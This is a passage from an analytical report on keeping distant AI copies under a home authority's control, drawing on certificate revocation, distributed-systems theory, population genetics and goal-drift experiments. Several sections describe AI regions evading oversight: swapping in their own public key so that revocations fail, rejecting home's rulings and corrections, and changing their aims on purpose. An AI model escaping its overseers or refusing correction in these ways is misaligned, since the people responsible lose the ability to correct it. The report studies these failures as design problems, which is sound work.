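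The industry is responding by shortening certificate lifetimes. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, is cutting its certificates from 90 days to 45. APNIC quotes Adam Langley of Google as saying, "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it." APNIC doubts that 45 days is short enough, since break-ins now take minutes. A civilization 50 light-years across can't use short terms unless a nearby authority handles renewals.

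Someone who does check still has to decide which authority to trust. In the system that Cooper and colleagues describe, the check may end at the top of the hierarchy or at an authority in the user's own domain, which they note is sometimes the most trusted. A region could use the same freedom to leave home's control by replacing home's public key with its own as the end point of every check. All its instances would then pass, and a revocation from home would have no effect inside the region. The change is purely administrative, and news of it might not reach home for 50 years.

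The parties that the region wants to deal with can still act on the revocation. Rivest argues that the person who accepts a certificate, not the issuer, should decide how recent the evidence must be, because that person bears the loss if it is wrong. His example is a badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room, who may want proof of employment no more than a day old. Between stars, those parties are neighbouring regions. Without using force, they can refuse to run the faulty region's copies, trade with it or relay its messages.

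Neighbouring regions can also act much sooner than home. If a faulty region and its neighbour are 10 light-years apart and both 50 light-years from home, the neighbour sees the trouble after 10 years, but home's order reaches it only after 100. If the faulty region sends out copies at half the speed of light, the first arrive in year 20. The neighbour would then have ten years to prepare if it used its own judgement, but would accept copies for 80 years if it waited for instructions.

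Smailes and colleagues tested a similar defence. They let the relays between planets discard messages from senders with revoked certificates, instead of leaving the check to the recipients. When an attacker heavily jammed the relays, this cut the average time to protect the network from about 63 minutes to 11. But their attacker had stolen the key of one ordinary user. They did not model a sub-authority that had gone wrong, which is the harder case here because it can certify any number of new users.

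Neighbours would also need a legitimate way to cut a region off. Otherwise any of them could accuse a rival, and nobody could appeal to home in time. Rivest describes a "suicide note", a message in which a key's owner uses that key to declare it invalid, and suggests that service providers might hold such a note in advance. Before receiving any copy authority, each new region could leave a note with several neighbours, who could release it only if most of them agreed. The authority to revoke would then be 10 light-years away instead of 50.

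Whether neighbouring regions would check for revoked copy authority depends on who would be harmed if they didn't. They have good reason to stop copies that threaten them. But if the faulty region supplies useful labour and the harm falls mainly on home, they may skip the check to avoid losing that labour, much as Chrome skips most online checks for revoked certificates partly because they slow page loading.

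### Captains six months from London

The English East India Company is a well-documented case of delegation under long delays. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, used logs, journals and ledgers to study the company's 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. Its agents in Asia were six to eight months from London, so years could pass before the directors punished anyone. The directors also depended on their own employees for most of their information. Oaths and money bonds didn't prevent misconduct by captains. The company eventually gave up most of its monitoring of employees and let ships' officers carry private goods between Asian ports, hoping this would satisfy them.

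After the company left the trade between Asian ports in 1680, its captains took it up for themselves, using company ships. The directors expected a ship to stay in Asia for about six months, but many captains deliberately missed the season for sailing home and stayed more than a year. Captains did not record this as misconduct, so Erikson and Bearman had to infer it. They counted a voyage as private trade if it lasted longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited, excluding trips back and forth between two ports. By this measure, 288 of the 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764 (27%) were private trade. The measure is indirect, but it fits the fact that captains with more experience of their route made more such voyages. Those who already knew four or more of the regions on their route did so 27 times out of 41 (66%), compared with 79 out of 303 (26%)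 for those who knew none.

The delays led to late fees on leased ships, which may have used up as much as 36% of a season's profits. Yet the company gained a great deal from the private voyages. When Erikson and Bearman removed those voyages from their map of the trade in 1712, 1720 and 1728, it split into two unconnected halves. Removing an equal number of other voyages to the same destinations did less damage. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports.

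The Dutch company kept tighter control through a single Asian headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Officials there concentrated on existing income and failed to open direct trade with China. Batavia also became a centre of corruption. The English directors had not planned their advantage; they complained about private trade throughout and brought it under control only in the later eighteenth century.

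Much of this would apply to AI. The home authority would learn about a region mainly from the region's own reports, and its penalties would arrive late. Local agents would find opportunities that nobody at home could see, and very tight terms would make them miss some of these. Batavia is the closest equivalent of a regional authority, and its history suggests that a strong regional centre can start to serve its own interests.

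The captains broke the rules because they could keep the profits, a motive that may not carry over to AI instances. An instance that owns nothing and retires when its task is done has no such reason, unless it inherited one from the master copy. But home would also lose the company's main remedy, because offering cargo space can't secure the loyalty of a worker that wants nothing for itself. The captains did eventually sail back to England, where the directors could at least question them.

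An AI region could also go wrong without any selfish motive, such as by sincerely concluding that home would want more copies. This failure would probably be more uniform than the captains' misconduct. Nearly three quarters of the company's voyages in those years showed no sign of private trade, so honest captains kept the official business going. In a region with a faulty master, there may be nobody to object or warn home.

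## Keeping distant master versions synchronized

A region that regularly compares its master version with those of its neighbours may find faults it could not detect alone. Comparing versions and exchanging updates in this way is called synchronization. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, because airlines, banks and websites keep copies of the same record in many places. Some of their theorems hold for any distance and any technology, so they also apply between stars.

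### Which change came first

An airline should grant a seat only if the request came before the flight filled up. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, defines "before" without using clocks, even for requests that go to different computers. One event happened before another if both occurred on the same computer in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events with no chain between them are *concurrent*, and neither can have influenced the other.

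Lamport took the idea from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have caused the other. His ordering depends only on messages actually sent, rather than on every signal that could have been sent.

Suppose two regions 10 light-years apart each revise their master in the same month. The revisions are concurrent, and more accurate clocks would not show which is older. If two observers pass each other at 30 kilometres a second, a typical speed for neighbouring stars, events 10 light-years apart that are simultaneous for one can be about nine hours apart for the other. For a ship passing at half the speed of light, the difference can be nearly six years.

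Computers can still agree on an order of events by constructing one. In Lamport's method, every message carries a number from the sender's counter, and each recipient moves its own counter past any number it receives. All sites then sort the events by number and settle ties by a fixed ranking of the sites. This order never puts an effect before its cause, but it orders concurrent events arbitrarily. *Light Cone Consistency* (2026) similarly concludes from physics that the events that could have influenced an observer, its past light cone, never supply one order for a whole network, so some component has to create it.

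This method is slow over long distances. Before a site can carry out a command, it must know that no command with a lower number is still on its way from any other site. Two sites 10 light-years apart would each wait about 10 years, and if one permanently stopped transmitting, the other could never carry out another command.

Dartmouth's *Coordinating Computers In a Relativistic Universe* (2025) describes a proof by the computer scientist Siddhartha Jayanti that an algorithm proved correct under ordinary physics remains correct for every observer, even when the machines move at close to the speed of light. Observers may disagree only about why it is correct. Engineers therefore don't have to start from scratch to account for relativity, but they still have to deal with the light-speed delay.

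### Ten years to read and write a register

Suppose the two regions share a register of permitted copies, and each keeps a complete version of it. One modest demand on such a register is *sequential consistency*: everything the regions read and write must fit into some single order that keeps each region's own actions in sequence. Lipton and Sandberg proved in 1988 that any such register obeys

read time + write time ≥ d

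where d is the time a message takes between the two sites. For these regions, d is ten years.

An example from copying illustrates the proof. Suppose signals take ten years to travel between two regions, and the civilization allows only one region at a time to run an experimental master. A region that wants to run one writes its claim in the register, then reads the other region's entry, and goes ahead if that entry is blank. If writing and reading together take nine years and both regions start on the same day, neither will have heard from the other by the time it finishes. Each finds the other's entry blank and goes ahead. No single order of events could have produced this, because the region that wrote second would have seen the first region's claim.

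Attiya and Welch, in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, made this proof precise and showed that the bound holds even with perfect clocks and known delays. They also gave two methods that meet it exactly. In one, a region can read its own copy of the register instantly, but a change takes effect everywhere ten years after it is announced. In the other, a region can record a change instantly but has to wait ten years for every reading. A region checks the register before each copy and seldom changes the rules, so it would choose instant reading.

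A stricter guarantee, *linearizability*, also requires the agreed order to match real time whenever one action finished before another began. On Earth this requires extra waiting, which Attiya and Welch traced to uncertainty about how long messages take. Between stars the delay is long but very predictable, so the stricter guarantee should require hardly any more waiting than the weaker one.

A shared pool of copying permits is harder to handle. Attiya and Welch proved that when two sites draw items from one queue and no item may be drawn twice, a draw takes at least d in the worst case. A region 10 light-years from its partner could therefore wait ten years for permission to make one copy. Splitting the pool before departure avoids this wait, but the result is the fixed quotas of the previous section. A running count of copies is easier to maintain because regions can add up their numbers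 in any order, but neither region can use the count to enforce a joint limit without waiting.

### When the record and the work conflict

The best-known result in this field is the CAP theorem, which grew out of a talk that the computer scientist Eric Brewer gave in 2000. The letters stand for consistency, availability and tolerance to network partitions, which are breaks that leave parts of a network unable to communicate. Gilbert and Lynch state in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that if messages can get lost, no service can both behave like a single up-to-date record and guarantee a response to every request.

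Their argument concerns the information available to a server. While its link to home is broken, a region can't determine whether home has withdrawn version 7 of the master or kept it, however long it waits. If an instance fails during that time, the region must either make a replacement from version 7, perhaps against an order already on its way, or leave the work undone.

Signals between stars usually arrive, so the CAP theorem doesn't strictly apply. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, notes that the theorem sets no deadline for an answer. A region that replied after twenty years would count as available, and a system that waited for a broken link to recover could be both consistent and available. He considers this definition of availability useless in practice. He proposes treating a break as a very long delay and asking how long each consistency guarantee makes people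 wait. Under linearizability, both reads and writes take longer as the delay grows, while sequential consistency allows one of the two to be instant.

The strongest guarantee that never makes anybody wait is *causal consistency* combined with eventual convergence of all copies. Causal consistency requires that nobody sees an effect without its cause. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a bulletin board. Sally writes that her son is missing and later that he has been found, and Joe answers that this is good news. A reader who receives Sally's first message and Joe's answer, but not her second message, will think Joe dislikes the boy. Between stars, this should rarely happen if everybody broadcasts directly by radio, because a reply from a third star can't overtake the message it answers. It could still happen after an interruption,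 or when regions send some of their news by a slower route.

Lee and colleagues also turned the choice into a sum. Leaving aside the time a machine needs for its own processing,

waiting time = message delay − tolerated inconsistency

where the last term is the number of years by which one region's picture of another may be out of date. Across 10 light-years, a region that insists on a current picture waits ten years for each answer. If it accepts a picture four years old, it waits six, and if it accepts one ten years old, it doesn't wait at all. When the link fails, the delay becomes infinite, so either the waiting or the inconsistency must too. That is the CAP theorem again. Home therefore has to decide in advance whether a region that hears nothing should stop or carry on with an ever older picture. An expiring licence makes it stop.

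### Three schemes for three stars

In this example, regions A and B are 4 light-years apart, A and C are 10 apart, and B and C are 12 apart. In year 0, the authority at C finds a flaw in the master version and has a repair ready. The table, calculated for this report, gives the year each region can start using the repair if nobody objects or proposes anything else.

| Scheme | Region C | Region A | Region B |
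|---|---|---|---|
| A decides and broadcasts | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A majority decides | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Everyone changes freely and merges | 0 | 10 | 12 |

**One centre broadcasts.** Only A may approve versions, and the others run whatever A last sent them. If A issues one version a year, B is four versions behind and C ten. No region has to wait to make a copy, and each master descends from the one before it, so regions never produce rival versions. The weakness is that C, which found the flaw, must wait twenty years for A's fix to arrive.

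A could also announce each version ten years before it takes effect, so that all three regions switch together and stay on the same version. This is the method with instant reading and slow changes, but A must wait ten years to use its own improvements.

Databases can avoid this wait with a two-tier system, which Gray, Helland and colleagues proposed in *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution* for computers that spend long periods disconnected. A disconnected machine makes provisional changes and works with them, and the system later applies them to a master copy. C could likewise use its repair at once, send it to A, and learn in year 20 whether A has accepted it. If A refuses, C has to withdraw a change that instances have been using for two decades.

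**A majority decides.** Any change needs the agreement of two of the three regions. Kleppmann notes that such a system waits only for the fastest majority, so a proposal from A needs only B's reply, which takes eight years. A proposal from C takes twenty years because its nearest partner, A, is farther away. Having a vote therefore doesn't speed up C's changes. C also can't be sure that its own master is current, since A and B may have approved a change it hasn't heard about yet.

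Three regions with majority voting can lose any one region and continue. Lamport's original method halts if one site fails, and a single centre can fail too. Gilbert and Lynch give the general condition that fewer than half the members may fail in networks that are reliable only some of the time.

Regions take longer to agree when they make rival proposals. If every message arrives within a known time, agreement needs one more round of messages than the number of failures the regions want to survive. Three regions that want to survive one failure therefore need two rounds. Each round lasts as long as a signal takes to cross the longest distance, 12 years, so the worst case is 24 years. Agreement can be harder on Earth, where messages may have no time limit. A 1985 proof showed that in that case, even one possible crash makes it impossible to guarantee agreement. Regions are better placed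 because they know when a signal is due and can treat silence after that date as a failure.

These guarantees assume that faulty members stop working rather than send false messages. Kleppmann warns that an algorithm designed only for crashes will probably fail to keep its guarantees if participants don't follow the protocol. A region with a faulty master might approve its own proposals, send conflicting messages to A and B, and go on voting for decades.

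The wait grows with the size of the civilization. In a calculation made for this report, the regions are spread evenly through a sphere with a radius of 50 light-years. A region at the centre would wait about 79 years to hear back from half of them, and one at the edge about 123 years.

**Regions revise freely and merge their changes later.** Each region can revise its master at any time, use the revision at once and send it to the others. C has its repair in year 0, and the others get it as soon as a light-speed signal can reach them.

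Copies end up the same only if the order of the changes doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues give the example of two sites that add 3 and 5 to a total and reach the same result in either order. Adding entries to a list of known dangers also works if each copy sorts the list the same way. Replacing a value does not, because the last replacement wins and the sites may disagree about which came last. They can settle the order with time stamps, as Google's Spanner database does, but then one site's change is lost.

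### How much is always missing

Even when every change merges perfectly, the masters are almost never identical. Suppose two regions are d light-years apart and each makes u changes a year. Everything that the first region changed in the past d years is still on its way to the second, which amounts to ud changes. The same number is travelling in the other direction. The backlog of changes not yet shared is therefore

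2ud

If two masters 10 light-years apart are each changed once a year, they always differ by about 20 changes. If each is changed 100 times a year, they differ by about 2,000. Faster computers and better transmitters don't reduce this difference. It doesn't grow over time, because an old change arrives for every new one sent.

Adding regions widens the gap. If A, B and C each make one change a year, A and C differ by 20 of their own changes, plus eight of B's that have reached A but not C.

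The three masters would become identical only if everybody stopped making changes for twelve years. Lee and colleagues remark that such systems, called *eventually consistent*, may never be consistent, because people rarely stop making changes.

A steady backlog does no harm if the changes are independent, but some of them will affect the same part of the master. The following estimate was made for this report. Divide the master into M equal parts, and let each change alter one of them at random. While a change travels to the other region, and during the same number of years before it was made, that region makes 2ud changes in ignorance of it. The number of clashes between the two regions each year is then

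2u²d / M

With 1,000 parts, a distance of 10 light-years and one change a year, the regions clash about once in 50 years. At ten changes a year they clash twice a year, and at 100 changes a year they clash 200 times a year. The number of clashes rises with the square of the rate of change but only in proportion to distance.

Database engineers have seen the same kind of growth. Gray and colleagues calculated that if any site may change anything at any time, ten times as many sites and ten times the traffic produce a thousand times as many conflicts to reconcile. They proposed using a master copy, or changes whose order doesn't matter. Some conflicts can't be resolved in either way, and these can make regional masters diverge permanently.

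### What fits through the channel

The figures so far treat an update as a single flash of light, although sending a large file takes time. A transmitter's beam spreads out as it travels, so the same equipment delivers a quarter of the data rate at twice the distance. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) gives transfer times for several kinds of file:

| File | 1 bit per second | 1 megabit per second | 1 gigabit per second |
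|---|---|---|---|
| A book (a megabyte) | 90 days | 10 seconds | under a second |
| A human genome (a gigabyte) | 250 years | 2 hours | 10 seconds |
| A human brain (a petabyte, roughly estimated) | 250 million years | 250 years | 90 days |

By the same estimate, an advanced AI might need a thousand times as much data as a brain, and sending it would take 250 years even at a gigabit per second.

Regions would therefore send changes instead of whole masters. If a typical change takes up a gigabyte, a link of one megabit per second can carry about 3,900 changes a year. A region that makes more than this builds up a second backlog, in a queue at its own transmitter, that grows without limit. With the same equipment at 100 light-years, the link carries only 39 changes a year. Using relay stations to split that distance into ten hops of 10 light-years restores the full rate, and adds little delay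 if the stations pass messages on promptly. Barlow's exploration scheme already has such a chain, which runs from each colony through its parent colonies back to Earth.

Barlow suspected that radio would still be too slow for system updates, so he suggested "fast packets", small probes that carry data between colonies at a tenth of the speed of light. A packet takes 100 years to cross 10 light-years, while a radio signal takes 10 years plus the time to send the file. At one megabit per second, the packet arrives first if the file is larger than about 350 terabytes, so a packet is the better choice for a brain-sized master. At 100 light-years, where the radio rate is only 10 kilobits per second, the threshold is about 35 terabytes.

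Packets and radio work best together. A digital fingerprint of the master is tiny, so two regions can check by radio whether they hold the same version, even if sending the version itself would take centuries. A mismatch shows only that the versions differ, and the fix may take a hundred years to arrive. Radio notices can also arrive long before the packets they refer to, so a region might read a warning about a version it has never seen.

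### Updates can carry infections

Barlow warned in his proposal that colonies that accept updates are more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. A region that installs updates can import faults from elsewhere in addition to developing its own.

A signature proves who sent an update, but it doesn't prove that the update is harmless. For a harmful update to reach every region, an attacker or a fault must compromise the centre under a broadcast scheme, two of the three regions under majority voting, or any one region under free merging. Under free merging, each new region is therefore another place where a harmful update can enter. To check every update, a region in contact with 50 others, each making 100 changes a year, would have to test 5,000 updates a year, or about 14 a day.

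A warning cannot catch up with a bad update, because both travel at the same speed. If A sends an update in year 0, finds a flaw in year 3 and immediately sends a warning, the warning reaches every region three years after the update, whether the region is 4 light-years away or 4,000. If all regions hold each update for three years before installing it, the warning arrives in time everywhere.

The holding period must be longer if A sends no warning, perhaps because the fault has impaired its judgement. If B installs the update as soon as it arrives in year 4, it discovers the flaw in year 7. Its warning reaches C in year 19, nine years after the update did. C would therefore have to hold every update for nine years, including genuine repairs that it needs urgently. Some region must also install each update first, because if they all wait to see how others fare, none of them learns how the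 update performs.

Regions could immediately obey orders that only restrict them, such as the withdrawal of a version, and hold back anything that adds to the master. This reduces the risk from bad code but gives attackers more reason to forge a withdrawal. A more cautious region might accept only descriptions of faults and write its own repairs. This would keep foreign code out of its master, but two regions that fix the same fault separately will probably fix it differently, so their masters would diverge further with each repair.

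### How far each scheme reaches

Distance limits each scheme differently, as the next table shows. The last column gives the fastest rate at which two regions can freely change a master of 1,000 parts while clashing no more than once a year, based on the earlier estimate.

| Distance (light-years) | Age of a broadcast version on arrival | Wait for the other region's vote | Free changes per region per year |
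|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 4.25 years | 8.5 years | 11 |
| 10 | 10 years | 20 years | 7 |
| 100 | 100 years | 200 years | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 0.7 |

Broadcasting works at any distance, provided an old version is still good enough when it arrives. If a master needs replacing every century, it can reach regions up to about 100 light-years away before its replacement is due. More distant regions can keep running old versions safely, but home is correcting problems as they stood generations ago.

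Voting works over only half the distance. If a change can wait a decade, the regions voting on it must lie within about 5 light-years of one another, and if it can wait a century, within about 50. Voting suits a few neighbouring stars making rare, important decisions, such as whether to replace the master altogether. It is too slow, even with the nearest star, for minds that run 1,000 times faster than humans and want to revise their master every few weeks.

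Free merging is the only scheme that lets a region fix an urgent problem immediately, without anyone else's approval. It can handle changes that merge in any order as fast as the link can carry them. For changes that may conflict, it works for a handful of revisions a year between close neighbours, and for about one a year or fewer at 1,000 light-years.

A civilization can use different schemes for different parts of its copying system. Gilbert and Lynch observe that engineers often divide a large system into parts and make a different choice for each. Kleppmann describes databases that keep strict order inside each data centre, where messages are quick, and only causal order between centres. Copy authority can be divided the same way. Inside one star system, where signals take hours, a regional authority can approve every copy against a single strict register. Between stars, the regions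 can merge their fault reports and catalogues freely and divide limits on copying into quotas fixed in advance. They can use a slow broadcast or a vote for the few parts of the master that everybody must hold in common.

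## How regional masters come to differ

If two regions adopt every change the other sends, the backlog between them never grows, and their masters stay nearly alike for as long as the exchange lasts. The masters differ permanently when one changes and the other never adopts the change. The change may come from a damaged file, a useful local repair, something an instance learned, a dispute about what a goal means, or a decision to diverge. Engineers can nearly eliminate file damage, but the same methods don't prevent the other causes.

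### Copying errors

Radiation and ageing hardware flip bits in stored files. The standard remedy is error correction, which means storing extra data that a machine can use to recover the original. In the simplest version, the machine keeps several copies, compares them regularly and rewrites any that differ from the majority. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), from the research group Forethought, considers whether advanced AI could keep a society's values fixed for millions of years, and counts accurate storage among the most solid parts of its argument.

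A calculation made for this report shows why. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, a single copy of a one-petabyte master would pick up about eight billion errors a year. With nine copies, repaired by majority vote once a year, a bit stays wrong only if it flips in at least five copies in the same year. The chance that this happens to even one bit of the master in a million years is about one in a million. More efficient error-correcting codes need much less extra storage. A machine can protect its calculations similarly by running each step several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common result.

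These methods assume that errors strike the copies independently. A flare that damages all nine at once would defeat the vote, and so would a bug in the repair program, so a region would want copies on several planets and more than one repair program. It can do all of this without contacting home, which means that distance makes no difference. (Errors in the machines that probes build from raw material are a separate problem.)

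However, error correction restores whatever version most of the copies hold. If a regional authority writes the same change into all nine copies, error correction will preserve the new version as reliably as it did the old one.

### Changes that error correction protects

Forethought distinguishes storing data correctly from what happens when a system processes that data correctly. An AI has to learn about the world to act in it, and so may end up with different aims even if every bit is intact and every program runs as written.

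Approved local improvements are the clearest example. The AIs at the flaring star described earlier rewrote their master to store everything three times and run more slowly. The new master contains no errors, and home might well have approved it. But each later improvement at that star will be designed for tripled memory, making home's updates harder to install there.

A regional master can also change by taking in what its instances learn. According to *Cognitive Cells* (2026), copies with identical parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) behave differently because their outputs involve chance, they receive different inputs, and they build up private memories. Replacing an instance with a new copy of the master removes only the memories, because the new copy's outputs still involve chance and it still receives its own inputs. If the region merges what an instance learned into the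 master, the effects of that instance's private history become permanent.

How much new material enters a regional master depends on what the region merges into it. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos distinguish two ways hereditary material can spread. A whole cell lineage can found the next generation, or only a fragment can pass into another lineage, as when bacteria pick up genes from their neighbours. A region that promotes an experienced instance to master takes in the effects of everything that happened to that instance. One that extracts a single skill takes in less, provided it can separate the skill from the rest. Forethought doubts that this is always possible. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's goals are similar, new knowledge could occasionally shift them.

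Forethought suggests asking many systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge independently and taking the majority view. This would remove drift that is effectively random, but not a bias that all the voters share. *Cognitive Cells* compares such a vote to averaging many voltmeters of one factory model, which cancels the noise in the readings but keeps the calibration error. A region's instances all descend from one master and have operated around one star, so a vote among them would preserve any bias they had all acquired there.

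Two regions can also come to interpret the same goal differently, even if its text is copied without error for a million years, because the concepts it refers to can shift. An instruction to harm no living thing, for example, depends on what counts as alive, and its writers may never have had to decide that for anything beyond the life they knew.

Forethought favours a central interpreter for complex goals, as far as the speed of light allows. Other systems would need only to predict its rulings and want to follow them, and could ask it about unclear cases. A region 10 light-years away would wait twenty years for each ruling. It could instead keep a stored copy of the interpreter and start it afresh for every question, so that the interpreter never built up a history. Two identical interpreters would return the same ruling if they received exactly the same question and used no randomness.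 But each region would write its own questions, and a complex situation can be summarised in many ways, which may lead to different rulings. Forethought recommends starting many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare their conclusions. If the answer depends on the order, something has gone wrong, though it may not be clear which answer is right.

Finally, a region may change its master's aims on purpose. Error correction then preserves the new aims, and other regions can at most learn from certificates who signed the change. Forethought describes an extreme defence in which an institution refuses to explore any idea that might unsettle its values, or halts progress altogether. With regions light-years apart, each would have to enforce this on itself. Such a ban would also rule out changes that home might welcome after hearing the arguments.

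### Migrants and the island model

Exchange is the main force against divergence, and population geneticists have a simple theory of how much exchange is enough. In the island model, which the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in 1931, there are a very large number of islands with N animals each, and in every generation a fraction m of each island's animals are migrants from a common pool. On each island, chance makes gene variants more or less common over time, which geneticists call drift. Migrants pull the frequencies back towards the average.

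The usual measure of the result is F_ST, the variance between islands in how common a gene variant is, divided by the largest value that variance could take. It is 0 if all the islands are alike and 1 if each island has lost all variation of its own. F_ST is also roughly the chance, F, that two gene copies drawn from one island descend from the same local copy. Each animal carries two copies of a gene, so an island has 2N of them, and in a steady state

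F = (1 − m)² × [1/(2N) + (1 − 1/(2N)) × F]

The factor (1 − m)² is the chance that neither copy arrived with a migrant. If neither did, they come from the same parent copy with chance 1/(2N), or else from two parent copies that were already related with chance F. For small m this gives

F_ST ≈ 1 / (1 + 4Nm)

The product Nm is the number of migrants arriving per generation. With one migrant every ten generations, F_ST is about 0.71. With one per generation it is 0.2, and with ten it is 0.02. For a given number of migrants, F_ST doesn't depend on the size of the island. A migrant makes up a smaller share of a large population, but a large population also drifts more slowly, and the two effects cancel. *Migration and inbreeding* quotes Wright's remark on how little interchange seemed necessary to keep populations similar.

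Conservation biologists turned this into the rule that one migrant per generation is enough. Mills and Allendorf (1996) explain in *La regla de un-migrante-por-generacion en conservacion y manejo* that this much exchange keeps most of the variation within each population while letting populations diverge in how common each variant is. They consider one migrant a minimum that may be inadequate for many natural populations, and suggest between one and ten per generation.

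The formula contains no term for delay. The model assumes that the average of the migrant pool never changes, so a migrant that set out ten thousand years ago has the same effect as one that set out yesterday. If masters behaved like islands, one accepted exchange per generation of masters would limit divergence as well at 1,000 light-years as at 10.

### Why edited masters fit the model badly

The rule is already unreliable for animals, and regional masters violate its assumptions more severely. Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, call the model behind these calculations the "Fantasy Island model" because real populations violate nearly all of its assumptions.

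Drift requires a population whose members reproduce by chance, but each region has only one master. Wherever two regions' masters differ, each region is uniform, so F_ST, a measure of genetic difference between populations, equals 1. F_ST is therefore the same whether the masters differ in one line or in every line.

The model also leaves out selection, but regions choose edits because they are useful locally. Whitlock and McCauley note that adaptation to local conditions increases the differences between populations. In the simulations in *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations*, the outcome depends on both how many migrants arrive and how long their genes persist. Likewise, an update that reaches the flaring star but doesn't work with tripled memory has no effect on the master there.

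Regions also do not exchange updates equally with all others. Populations that exchange migrants mostly with their neighbours differ more than the island model predicts for the same number of migrants, and similarity falls off fastest when the populations lie along a line. Barlow's chains of colonies, in which each colony reports to its parent, come close to that arrangement.

The model describes a balance that populations can take a long time to reach. By Whitlock and McCauley's formula, a population of 1,000 with one migrant per generation needs about 277 generations to get halfway there. Regional masters also start as copies of one ancestor, and according to *Intergenic DNA sequences from the human X chromosome*, populations that split from a common ancestor can go on diverging slowly even with 3.3 migrants per generation.

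Edited masters may never reach a balance at all. Suppose two regions each make u changes a year, and each permanently refuses a fraction r of the other's changes. In a calculation made for this report, the refusals after t years add up to

2urt

If two regions each make ten changes a year and each refuses only 1% of the other's, refusals leave 200 lasting differences between their masters after 1,000 years and 2,000 after 10,000 years. If the regions are 10 light-years apart, another 200 changes are in transit between them at any time, so refusals account for most of the difference after the first 1,000 years.

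Whitlock and McCauley also warn that a low F_ST doesn't prove that two populations are still exchanging genes, because recently separated populations still look alike. Likewise, two regions that stopped accepting each other's changes last year would have almost identical masters.

### When two masters become two lineages

A better test examines what the regions do with each other's changes, certificates, corrections and judgements.

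The most technical question is whether changes made separately can still be merged. Engineers can already combine two language models with a common ancestor by averaging their parameters. They usually judge the result by the *loss barrier*, which is how much worse the worst blend of the two models performs than the originals do on average. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a shared starting point matters most, and the guarantees weaken as the models diverge. In the experiments in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier rose with the length of separate training but stayed moderate even at five times the reference training period. This is probably because the training method, LoRA, can change a model only in a restricted way. Regions that restricted their changes similarly might keep their masters compatible for longer than regions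 that retrained the whole model.

Certificates are easier to check. A region honours another's certificates if it will run, or work with, the instances that the other has signed.

Accepting correction means withdrawing a version or reversing a decision because the other region found a fault in it. A region can easily promise this, so the evidence that counts is that it has carried out a correction that harmed its own interests.

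Fresh instances of each master judge the same list of hard cases to test whether the two masters decide alike. Even two instances of one master may disagree by chance. If they disagree on 2% of cases, a list of 1,000 will produce about 20 disagreements, usually between 11 and 29. A total of 45 between instances of different masters would point to a real difference. The cases need to be new each time, because a region could train its master to give the expected answers to a familiar list.

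The tests can give different results. Two identical masters that each want energy for their own copies would merge perfectly but refuse every correction that reduced their energy supply. A lineage is defined as a line that no longer accepts changes or correction from the others, so the merging and correction tests determine whether a master has become a separate lineage, while the other two tests give warning.

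The example below uses the flaring star, 10 light-years from home, and its figures are invented. The written purpose of the star's region is still to catalogue living things and harm none.

| Test | Year 500 | Year 3,000 | Year 3,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home's updates that the region can use | 60% as sent, the rest after rewriting | 20% as sent, most of the rest after rewriting | The region installs none |
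| Certificates | Both honour the other's | Both honour the other's | The region rejects home's |
| Correction | The region withdraws a repair that miscounted rare species | The region disputes one ruling and accepts the others | The region refuses all |
| Disagreements in 1,000 test cases | 22 | 45 | 46 |

By year 500 the two masters have much less code in common, but they still count as one lineage on every test. Around year 3,000 the region finds films of self-copying molecules under the ice of a moon. It counts them as alive and stops mining there. Home's catalogue covers only things with cells, so home rules that the films are not alive and that mining may resume. The region keeps its ban, sends its evidence and asks for a new ruling. The test cases show that the masters now interpret the same goal differently, but home and the region are still one lineage.

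In year 3,400 the second ruling arrives and goes against the region. The region rejects it, replaces home's public key with its own and stops installing updates. There are now two lineages, although the test cases have hardly changed since year 3,000. Home learns of the break in year 3,410, and the updates it sent before then keep arriving until year 3,420.

A split can also happen without a disagreement, for example if the share of usable updates falls to zero and a region stops reading them.

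### Experiments with today's AI agents

Nobody has observed masters diverging over centuries, but researchers have begun to measure how far AI agents stray from their instructions and from one another.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while news stories and emails pushed the agent towards another, such as cutting emissions. The drift score measured how far this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent spent in line with its goal, from 0 for no drift to 1 for the most possible. Agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift in every case.

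In a harder version, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the original one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted, mostly by failing to sell shares they no longer had reason to hold. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Arike and colleagues suspect that agents copy patterns from their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

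*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found that newer models resist the original pressure almost completely. But when these models took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see the record of its actions, many continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted doing so. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the task. An instance newly copied from a faultless master could likewise inherit drift by reading its predecessor's records.

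Drift is also hard to catch while it is happening. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this is because it builds up gradually through actions that each look reasonable.

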